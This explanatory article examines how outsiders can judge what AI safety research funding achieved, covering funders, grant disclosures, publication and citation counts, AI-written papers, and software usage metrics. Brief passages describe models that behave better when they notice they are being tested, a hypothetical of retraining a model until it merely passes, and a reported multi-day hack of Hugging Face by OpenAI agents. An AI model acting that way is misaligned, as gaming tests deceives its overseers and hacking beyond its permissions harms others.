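# How outsiders can judge whether AI safety research funding produced results

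## What safety funding pays for and what an outsider can see

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers try to build models that reliably do what people intend, which the field calls alignment, or test models for dangerous abilities. Other projects, called fieldbuilding, train and recruit people to do the research. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for all of this. Outsiders who want to know what the money achieved cannot read the funders' files, so they rely on papers, software, job changes, occasional mentions in government documents, and whatever funders publish about their grants.

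### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

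*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, is the easiest source to use for most other private funders. The table combines its figures, as of 1 November 2026, with Coefficient Giving's own.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own projection of commitments |
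| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target from hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | A plan covering all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100M | A plan from a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its own total, mostly for AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |

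Adding these rows up would not give a reliable total. Funders give to one another's grantees and sometimes to one another, so some dollars would count twice. Definitions of "safety" also differ. Manifund gets $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, not $351 million, because it adds up two whole funds from the public database. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gives under the heading of "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas under that heading: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves.

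Governments also fund AI safety research. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has budgeted £66 million for its AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The institute does its own research and also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for outside researchers. The fund had £27 million in total support when the institute announced the first 60 grants, and its backers include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year.

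AI companies give outside researchers both cash and computing time. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's own model-training service. NVIDIA has promised UK researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Donated computing is hard to compare with a cash grant because the donor sets the price. Companies also employ their own safety researchers, and there is even less public information about that spending. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that AI companies invest substantially in model safety but gives no figure.

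### What a grant announcement contains

The nonprofit Resolution was about a month old, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), when it announced the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives more detail than most such posts. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a firm base and $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, and six weeks passed between their first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

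Resolution does not give the number of years the money is meant to last, so outsiders cannot work out an annual budget. (Coefficient Giving did give terms for two other large grants: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.) Resolution also does not define hiring success or name a research result that would count as success. The stated aim is to speed up progress towards alignment that people can trust with more confidence, or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard. That is a reasonable aim for research, because a well-founded negative result is worth having, but it also means that almost any honest finding would fit.

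The published conditions concern what goes into the research. If the remaining $52 million arrives, an outsider will learn that Resolution recruited well and needed the computing power, but nothing about the findings. The private agreement may well contain other conditions.

### From money to impact

Many steps lie between paying for safety research and making the world safer. Suppose a foundation gives a university group $600,000 over two years to build a test for one problem, which is that some models behave better when they notice they are being tested. The money pays for salaries and computing time. After two years the group has a paper, free software that runs the test, and two newly trained researchers. These are the grant's outputs, the things it directly produced.

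An AI company then starts running the test before each release, and once holds a model back for retraining. This is an outcome, a change in what others do because of an output. The foundation cares about outcomes because it hopes they lead to impact, the final effect it wants, which here is a lower risk of harm from AI. Any of these steps can fail. Nobody may use the software, or the company may retrain the model until it passes the test without changing the underlying behavior. In the second case there is an outcome but no impact, and the risk may even rise because the company now trusts a model it shouldn't.

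Each successive result of the funding is harder for an outsider to see. Anyone can find the paper, but outsiders can tell whether the company uses the test only if the company publishes that information. The reduction in risk leaves no record.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant, and the grant's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. If the company's own staff had already begun a similar test and would have finished it nine months after the grant-funded one, the effect is that testing began nine months earlier. If the company released two models in those nine months, the grant changed the testing of two models. If another foundation was ready to pay the same $600,000, the test would have existed anyway, and the grant's effect is whatever the other foundation did with the money it kept. Researchers have ways to estimate counterfactuals, but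 an announcement almost never contains the information they need.

Attribution is the separate problem of deciding how much of a result to credit to one funder among several causes. Suppose the same group has $300,000 from a government and $100,000 worth of computing time from a company, in addition to the first funder's $600,000. Splitting the credit by money gives 60, 30 and 10 percent. But if the project needed all three contributions, each funder can truthfully say that the test would not exist without its support. Adding up those claims would count one test three times.

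*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters in a single year. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) goes further and claims that an early grant succeeded. In August 2023, four people with budgets to give away on the platform put $143,000 into starting Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, and Manifund counts Resolution's $160 million as evidence of the grant's success. The $160 million is evidence that the early backers spotted people whom a much larger funder later wanted to support. But it is itself funding for later work, and Timaeus was only one part of what Coefficient Giving was funding. How much credit the $143,000 deserves depends on whether Timaeus would have found its first money elsewhere.

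### Why impact is the hardest link to observe

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare malaria cases in villages with and without them. Safety funders mostly want to prevent an event that has not happened, and they have no comparison group, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the research worked. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 10 percent without any safety research, and all the research together halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 95 percent if the research worked and 90 percent if it did nothing. The ratio is about 1.06, which should barely change anyone's view of whether the research worked. For a single grant, which might shift the chance by a tiny fraction of a percentage point, the ratio is practically 1.

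People can count smaller incidents. In 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate it independently. But the count also rises when more people use AI and when investigators get better at finding incidents, so good safety work could increase it.

Research is even harder to judge before the systems it is meant for exist. UK AISI warns that alignment methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so a method that looks successful now may be useless later. Theory that seems to have no use now may also turn out to matter for a system that nobody has built. Resolution aims its work at superintelligence, so anyone who judges the grant before such a system exists has to judge the research by its promise.

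Even the people who choose the grants are often unsure of their value. The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) are unusually candid about this uncertainty in *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Linchuan Zhang had recommended $71,000 for work on US rules for prediction markets and wrote afterwards that, even with hindsight, he was "still a bit confused" about how happy to be with the grant. Oliver Habryka backed $100,000 for a mathematical alignment agenda largely because of references, after finding nobody who could explain the work to him in a fairly straightforward way. Both could question the applicants, so an outsider with only the published paper has less to go on than they did.

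### Who can obtain what

A member of the public gets announcements, research papers and database entries. Public explanations of grants have become less detailed while the sums have multiplied. EA Funds, the organization that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, had published reports in which managers explained their reasoning, which it found excellent but time-consuming. It later launched a grants database that, at launch, listed only the fund that paid, a project summary, the recipient and the amount. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the organization wrote a brief summary page for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, and that readers have had the database since then.

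A small donor reading the same material wants to know whether another $1,000 would make any difference. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects seeking money, says that nobody outside can tell a fully funded project from one that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. Manifund helps somewhat, because it shows how much a project has raised and the reasons individual grantmakers gave. One grantmaker who put $50,000 into Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue, argued that the group has trouble getting money from the usual sources. That claim bears on whether another donation would make a difference, and a donor can at least check it against the group's other listed grants. Personal advice is for larger donors. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give over $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy offers its advisory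 service to donors of at least $1 million a year.

Journalists can use their time, their contacts and nonprofits' tax returns to investigate funders. US nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, which anyone may request, though few people do. The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's grants for the year at about $41 million. That figure reached readers on 4 December 2026, eleven months after the year ended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), adds that the foundation had approved $1 billion in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million of it, so it would be wrong to report that the foundation "gave $1 billion".

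Press figures need to be read as carefully as the funders' own. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put Redwood Research's grant at $36 million, while Coefficient Giving's figure that month was more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure might be one year's share or a separate grant, but an outsider can't tell from the two figures alone.

Legislators can require answers, mainly about public money. They see budget lines such as the £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute, and they can ask the responsible minister how the department checks its own performance. In one written reply to a UK parliamentary committee, DSIT described planned reviews of a cybersecurity bill and regular performance tracking, and referred the committee to its annual report. Legislators can learn from such a reply which checks exist, but not what a particular research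 grant changed. For that, they would have to ask about the grant itself, and the department would have to know the answer.

### Grant databases and their gaps

The largest of several attempts to collect the scattered records in one place is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants and 800 funders. Its software gathers funders' own lists, tax returns and recipients' disclosures. Manifund (2026) acknowledges that AI does most of the sorting by cause and may get it wrong, and that staff enter their best guess where a funder reports nothing. Individual grants make up 9 percent of the $47 million that Trace lists for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the rest is an estimate.

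Trace is also missing any grants that its sources leave out. Coefficient Giving says that its databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants and that entries usually appear within a few months. But on 1 November 2026, Manifund could not find the Resolution grant, the Redwood Research grant, or a $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety work there. Those three grants total at least $240 million, and they include the largest safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. All the 2026 grants the database listed for its main AI fund totaled $240.6 million. Totals for past years also change. Within two weeks, the 2025 total for another of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

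Some gaps in the public record come from delay and will close with time, but others are deliberate. The Long-Term Future Fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 leaves out 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, at their request. The fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million in that period, so the report omits about one grant in six and about 12 percent of the money. Manifund found that the public database lists roughly 123 fewer grants and $4.9 million less than the fund's own payout totals over its whole life.

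The missing grants are probably not a random sample. Coefficient Giving does not publish a grant when publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political settings. Grants for work with governments are therefore more likely to be missing than grants for university research intended for publication. A hit rate (the share of grants judged successful) calculated from the public entries leaves out some of the grants most likely to have changed a policy, or to have tried and failed.

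## Publications and citations

Papers are the easiest result of a grant to find, so outsiders often begin by counting them. Counting requires deciding which papers belong to the field, searching for them, matching them to grants, and dividing the credit when a paper had several funders. Published counts of AI safety papers range from 80 to about 56,000, mostly because people made these choices differently.

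### What counts as a safety paper

*AI safety* (2020), by Juric, Sandic and Brcic, is an early attempt to survey the field's publications. They wrote search queries for eleven areas, from AI ethics to interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system), and adjusted them in Scopus, a large commercial database of research, until about 90 percent of a sample of the results was relevant. This check measures how many of the results are irrelevant, but not how many relevant papers a query missed. They could not write a usable query for some areas, such as verifiability. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords, so a funder worried about superintelligence would not recognize much of this work as part of its field.

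The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, also chose a broad definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects, including work on explainability, biased decisions and image classifiers that fail on noisy data. It excludes research agendas and most work on public policy, so a funder of policy research could support years of work and add almost nothing to ETO's count. Staff labeled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules to predict the labels. They kept the rules whose positive predictions were correct at least 74 percent of the time and used them to train a program that classified all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection.

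ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2 percent of all AI research. The newer country table in ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with an American author. That is 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted only technical work that could prevent large-scale misuse or accidents, and found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 383 company papers, but it also covered Meta and Microsoft, spanned about five years, and included research on bias and on problems that appear after a model's release. Papers from six American universities brought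 its total to 1,178.

These counts differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the definition of safety matters. A better test is to sort the same papers twice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check each match. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition built around misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Their collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's first-stage classifier put only 27.3 percent of these under safety, with 31.0 percent under reliability and explainability, 32.1 percent under general machine learning and 9.6 percent under ethics. The difference reflects both the definitions and how each team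 applied them.

A grant for research on making image classifiers robust would add papers to ETO's count but none to Silva and Oduro's.

### Where the papers come from

Most of the newest counts cover conferences, where machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety research, based on their titles and abstracts.

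| Count | Where they looked | Period | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles of all kinds | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 5 companies, 6 universities | Jan 2020–Mar 2025 | 1,178 |
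| Delaney and colleagues | 3 companies | Jan 2022–July 2024 | 80 |

Even with a clear definition, a count will miss papers that aren't in the database. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found that it had no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. Their data also left out an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. All of OpenAI's generative AI research in their data had 17,709 citations, so including this paper would have raised the total by almost three quarters. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their report after errors in their code excluded some relevant papers.

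Counts of AI safety papers depend on how borderline cases are classified. Silva and Oduro had one model screen all 69,290 papers with instructions to keep anything doubtful, which left 3,172 safety candidates. A second pass, based on how central safety was to each paper, cut the number to 2,182. To test the labels, they ran a model from a different developer on samples. The two models agreed on 98 percent of papers in the first pass and 85 percent in the second. But most papers passed the second screening, so even two careless readers would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.46 for this pass. One of the researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed in the second pass and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. The figure of 2,182 is therefore reasonable but uncertain,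 and a different model could easily have changed it by a few hundred.

### Matching papers to funders

The usual way to connect a paper with a grant is through the paper's acknowledgements, where researchers thank their funders. The same funder often appears under different names. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues extracted 78,333 funding agency names from Scopus and had to merge variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research". A search for papers funded by Coefficient Giving must also include its old name, Open Philanthropy.

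*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full text of roughly 2,300 safety papers for a list of known safety organizations and funders. About 600 had a confirmed link to at least one. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute, another safety funder, in 8.

Those numbers are lower bounds, since researchers forget to thank funders and the search covered only the first part of the acknowledgements. Even so, ten papers in more than seven years of conferences is very few for the hundreds of grants the Long-Term Future Fund has made, though many of those grants may never have been aimed at a conference paper. An acknowledgement can also give a funder too much credit, because researchers rarely specify the amount or whether the money paid for the research or for a fellowship that ended before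 the research began.

In the same search, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Linked papers grew thirtyfold, but most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to safety money. Readers can't tell from the acknowledgements whether these researchers would have taken up the subject anyway once chatbots became important, or whether early grants made safety a respectable topic and others followed. In the second case, the funders deserve credit even for papers with no visible link to them.

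When a paper has several funders or institutions, whole counting gives each one credit for the full paper, while fractional counting divides the credit among them. Strauss and colleagues divided credit by author, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced their total from 1,178 safety papers to 693 (from 795 to 438 for universities and from 383 to 255 for companies) because many papers had co-authors elsewhere. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the safety papers in the three-conference count but led only 42 of them.

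Suppose twelve papers thank a foundation for funding, and eight of them also thank one other funder. Whole counting credits the foundation with all twelve papers, while dividing the joint papers equally between their funders credits it with eight. If the foundation paid a quarter of the cost of the joint papers, dividing them by share of cost credits it with six. An outsider can rarely work out the last figure, and none of the three shows how many papers would not have been written without the foundation's money.

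### Comparing citations fairly

A count of papers gives forgotten and famous papers equal weight, so reviewers often use citations, the number of later papers that refer to a work. But older papers have had more time to be cited, and some subjects have larger audiences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that computer vision had the strongest citation impact of five AI subfields.

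A field-normalized citation score corrects for both:

**score = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year**

Suppose a grant produced three papers. The first, from 2023, has 60 citations against an average of 40 for its field and year, so it scores 1.5. The second, from 2025, has 9 citations against an average of 6, so it also scores 1.5. The third, from 2024, has 4 citations against an average of 20, so it scores 0.2. The grant's mean score is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 1.07, slightly above the world average. Raw citation counts would have made the first paper look more than six times as good as the second.

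The score depends heavily on the choice of field. ETO found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A paper with 28 citations therefore scores 1.0 against other safety work and 1.75 against AI as a whole. (A proper score would use averages for a single year rather than six, but the problem would be the same.) A safety funder that compares its papers with AI research in general can score well above 1.0 even if its papers are only average for the safety field.

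A score of 1 is also better than it looks, because a few papers collect very large numbers of citations and pull the average far above the typical paper. Among the papers in Gnewuch and colleagues' data that thanked no funder, the average was 49 citations, but the median (the middle paper's count) was 10, which is a score of about 0.2. When a grant has only three papers, one highly cited paper can determine the average. Counting how many of a grant's papers are among the most cited tenth of their field and year is often more informative. ETO uses a cutoff of this kind when it compares countries.

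### Company money and citations

Gnewuch and colleagues sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders named in the acknowledgements. They then compared how often other researchers had cited the papers in each group.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Other funders only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
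| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The medians show a large gap. In the paper's headline comparison, 12 percent of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none, but this is much weaker evidence than the medians. The percentages come from dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The company-funded group's h5-index was 570, meaning that 570 of its papers from the five years had at least 570 citations each. Company-funded papers therefore needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while papers with other funding needed 893. The method also favors small groups. If a group doubled in size by adding papers with the same spread of citations, its h5-index would rise but not double, so its high-impact percentage would fall even though the papers were no worse.

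The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and treats this as 13.3 percent of the variation in citations. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, about 1.8 percent, so knowing who funded a paper helps very little in predicting how many citations it has.

The study's design can't show whether company money causes the extra citations. Companies can choose to fund researchers who are already well known, and they may supply computing power or software that makes a paper more useful to others. More than half of the company-funded papers were in language processing and computer vision, and the comparison of medians adjusts for neither subfield nor year. Papers by company employees may also have been counted as unfunded, because the study sorted papers by their acknowledgements and few people acknowledge their own employer for paying their salary.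 NeurIPS is missing because the Scopus data didn't match it.

Citation counts can mislead when comparing safety research grantees with company laboratories. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for papers by authorship and found that generative AI papers from five companies averaged 78 citations, against 22 for those from six universities. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more total citations than any of the universities. Some of that difference surely reflects good research, but people also read a company's papers because they use its models, and a university group with a grant doesn't have that audience.

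### Two years after a grant

Funders often want to judge a grant soon after it ends, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, give a reason not to use citations for this. They tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields, and measured novelty by whether an article combined earlier knowledge in a new way. Novel articles were slower to gain recognition and tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected. Their VoxEU summary, *Bias against novelty in science*, reports that novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited when citations were counted for less than five years, and became significantly more likely to be only after at least nine years.

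Suppose a two-year grant began in January 2024 and led to a conference paper in December 2025. A review in January 2026 would have only one month of citations. A review two years after the grant ended would still fall in the period when novel work tends to look worse than routine work. The paper would reach the nine-year mark at the end of 2034.

*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) describes several studies in which short citation periods gave much the same results as long ones. In British life and physical sciences, for instance, citations after one year correlated strongly with citations after ten. Long-neglected papers that suddenly become famous were rare. But the British result concerns large groups of papers, where a few late successes hardly change the total. A foundation that expects a few projects to account for most of the total value is looking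 for those late successes, and it may have only a dozen papers to judge.

AI research also moves faster than science did in 2001. Gnewuch and colleagues found that AI papers receive the most citations about two years after they appear, so nine years is probably too long to wait, though it is unclear by how much. A high citation count after two years is decent evidence that other researchers noticed the work, but a reviewer can learn very little from a low one, especially if the funder chose the grant because it was unusual.

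### Work that never becomes a paper

Safety researchers publish a good deal of their work outside journals and conferences. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that considerable research was appearing only on preprint servers, or in blogs and the comments below them, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons. According to the LessWrong post, its three-conference count misses workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work.

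Preprints and forum posts are hard to add to a publication count. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they had not been peer reviewed and because the same paper often appears first as a preprint and later at a conference, so it would be counted twice. Forum posts range from reports on a year of research to ideas written up in an afternoon, so anyone counting them would have to either treat them all alike or read every one.

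Companies have their own reasons for not publishing papers. Delaney and colleagues mention that a safety method may also make a model more capable, so publishing it helps competitors, and that describing a defense may help people get around it. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues left system cards, the reports on a new model's abilities and risks that companies release with it, out of their count. If a grant paid outside testers whose results appeared only in a system card, their count would not include those results. A policy report may have its main influence through citations in government documents, which scholarly counts mostly miss.

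The gap may be widest in the subjects that worry safety funders most. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 papers were mainly about four of these subjects: scheming and deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risks, and control, which means using a model safely even if it has harmful aims. Only two of the 28 were about control. They conclude that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. That is true of the conferences, but it doesn't show that nobody does the research. Some of the research is also new. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and preprints as well, and found no papers on control up to July 2024.

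Negative results are also easy to miss. The three big conferences accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions, and papers about failed attempts tend to be harder to get past reviewers. Suppose the university group with the $600,000 grant finds that current methods can't produce a reliable test for models that behave better under observation. It explains why in a forum post, and three other groups drop similar plans. The grant may have saved more money than it cost, but it would show no papers and no citations. The same could happen to Resolution, whose aims include findings of this kind.

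### AI-written papers

Counts also have the opposite problem, because papers have become much easier to produce. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how much of the computer science on arXiv, the main preprint server, comes from language models. One commercial detector put the share of AI-written papers at 2.7 percent in 2023 and 23.3 percent in 2025, and the share among review papers at 7.4 and 43.3 percent. A second method, based on statistical patterns in the text, put the 2025 shares at 18.9 percent overall and 28.2 percent for reviews. The estimates differ, particularly for reviews, but both methods show a steep rise. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, its highest monthly total, and in October it began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month.

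Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who began writing with language models then produced between 23.7 and 89.3 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Critics replied that the method was biased because it dated the start of AI use from the first abstract that a detector flagged. A scientist is more likely to be flagged in a month with many abstracts, so AI use could appear to raise output even if it had no effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the original finding against this objection.

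If the effect is real, a group that used to publish ten papers in a grant period would now publish between twelve and nineteen with the same funding, without necessarily discovering more. A funder that paid per paper, as Australia's government once did with universities, would pay more for the same research. The number of papers is therefore a poor way to compare a 2026 grant with a 2021 grant.

Shares are more reliable than totals because they remove growth that affects every subject. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three big conferences rose from 101 to 744, about sevenfold, while their share of all accepted papers rose from 1.5 to 6.1 percent, about fourfold. Field-normalized citation scores have a similar advantage, because if new papers add citations to everything, the average rises too and the score stays the same. Neither correction helps if AI has made writing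 papers easier in some subjects more than in others.

Good prose is also no longer a rough guide to careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written with language models, more complex writing went with lower quality, the reverse of the older pattern. This is a problem for counts that rely on titles and abstracts, as all the recent conference counts do. A language model asked to make an abstract more appealing can also easily add a sentence about safety.

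Peer review is supposed to filter out weak papers, but some reviewers also use AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, that about 21 percent of the official reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. It also cites an earlier study which found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. Some of the 999 safety papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 may therefore have got in partly because AI raised their review scores.

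## Software tools, datasets and benchmarks

When outsiders adopt a software tool, that is much stronger evidence that they found the work useful than a citation would be, because switching tools usually takes effort and citing a paper takes one line. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, had already built its own testing software when it considered Inspect, a free toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, published in November 2024, the staff expected to spend perhaps weeks moving old tests across and to lose some control over the design, but they switched after trying Inspect for three months.

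Few users publish their reasons like this. For most tools, outsiders have to rely on counts that websites produce automatically.

### What the usage counts record

Most AI researchers write code in Python and install each other's tools from PyPI, a public registry. As Shen and Sood explain in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), the registry's log records, for each download, the package, its version, the time and the installing program. It doesn't identify people. Some downloads come from bots that copy the registry to other servers, and analysts can exclude downloads by known bots.

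Automated builds are harder to remove. Many teams have a server that reinstalls everything and reruns their tests whenever someone changes the code. If a team of four makes 20 changes a day and tests each one on three versions of Python, it generates 60 downloads a day of every tool it uses, or about 1,300 in a working month. A company with 500 engineers and its own internal copy of the tool may generate only one. Filtering by installer doesn't remove automated builds, because they also use pip, the standard installer. A sample query in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* counts only pip downloads and still finds 24.3 million in 30 days for pytest, a tool for testing code.

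A better sign is other software that needs the tool to run, because its programmers have accepted that their work may break if the tool does. Registries list these dependent packages, but anyone can publish a package. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) identified 71,710 spam packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and linked them to tea, a scheme meant to pay developers according to how much other software depended on theirs. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam. A reviewer should therefore check what the dependent packages are before counting them. The lists also leave out private code, including most of what AI companies write for their own use.

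### Fake stars

GitHub, where most open-source developers share their code, lets users star a project, and people often quote the number of stars as a measure of popularity. Several websites sell stars. Swierzy and colleagues cite prices of €0.08 for a star that GitHub soon removes and €0.80 for one from a more convincing account, so even 1,000 of the better kind would cost only €800.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred ten or more of the same projects, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within 30 days. The search flagged 6.0 million stars. A project can receive fake stars without buying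 any, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects that had a sudden burst of suspected fake stars and got more than a tenth of their total stars that way. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

By January 2025, 90 percent of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. This suggests that most of the detections were right, although nobody can check directly whether a star is fake. At the peak, in July 2024, about one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars that month had a fake star campaign.

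Most of the flagged projects were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. But among the surviving projects that He and colleagues examined, AI was the most common subject apart from spam, and many of the AI projects were startup products or code for academic papers. A funder who ranks AI projects by stars is therefore relying on a number that some AI developers have paid to raise, although these findings are not evidence that safety grantees buy stars.

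Bought stars seem to do little to increase use. Shen and Sood took 622 new Python packages, asked acquaintances to star a random 100 of them, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 in that group. Three months later they detected no effect on downloads. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of some packages from about 20 to 100, and again found no effect on later use. Both boosts were small, so a larger one might still increase use. He and colleagues found that fake stars attracted attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

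If a project's popularity was bought, other records should therefore fail to match it. He et al. matched some of the flagged projects to 738 packages in software registries. The packages had a median of 380 stars, but 70 percent had no other packages depending on them. Swierzy et al. advise reviewers to look for such mismatches and check how the counts grew over time, since a long history is the hardest to fake.

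### Who uses Inspect

A test in Inspect has three parts, which *BenchMarker* (2026), an academic project built on the toolkit, calls the task, the solver and the scorer. For the invented university group, whose test looks for models that behave better when they notice they are being tested, the task would be a set of prompts, some with signs of a test and some without. The solver would be the model, perhaps with tools such as a web browser, and the scorer would be a rule or a second model that grades the answers. Inspect can run the same test on different companies' models and keep a detailed log. It also provides sealed-off environments where an AI agent can run code without damaging anything.

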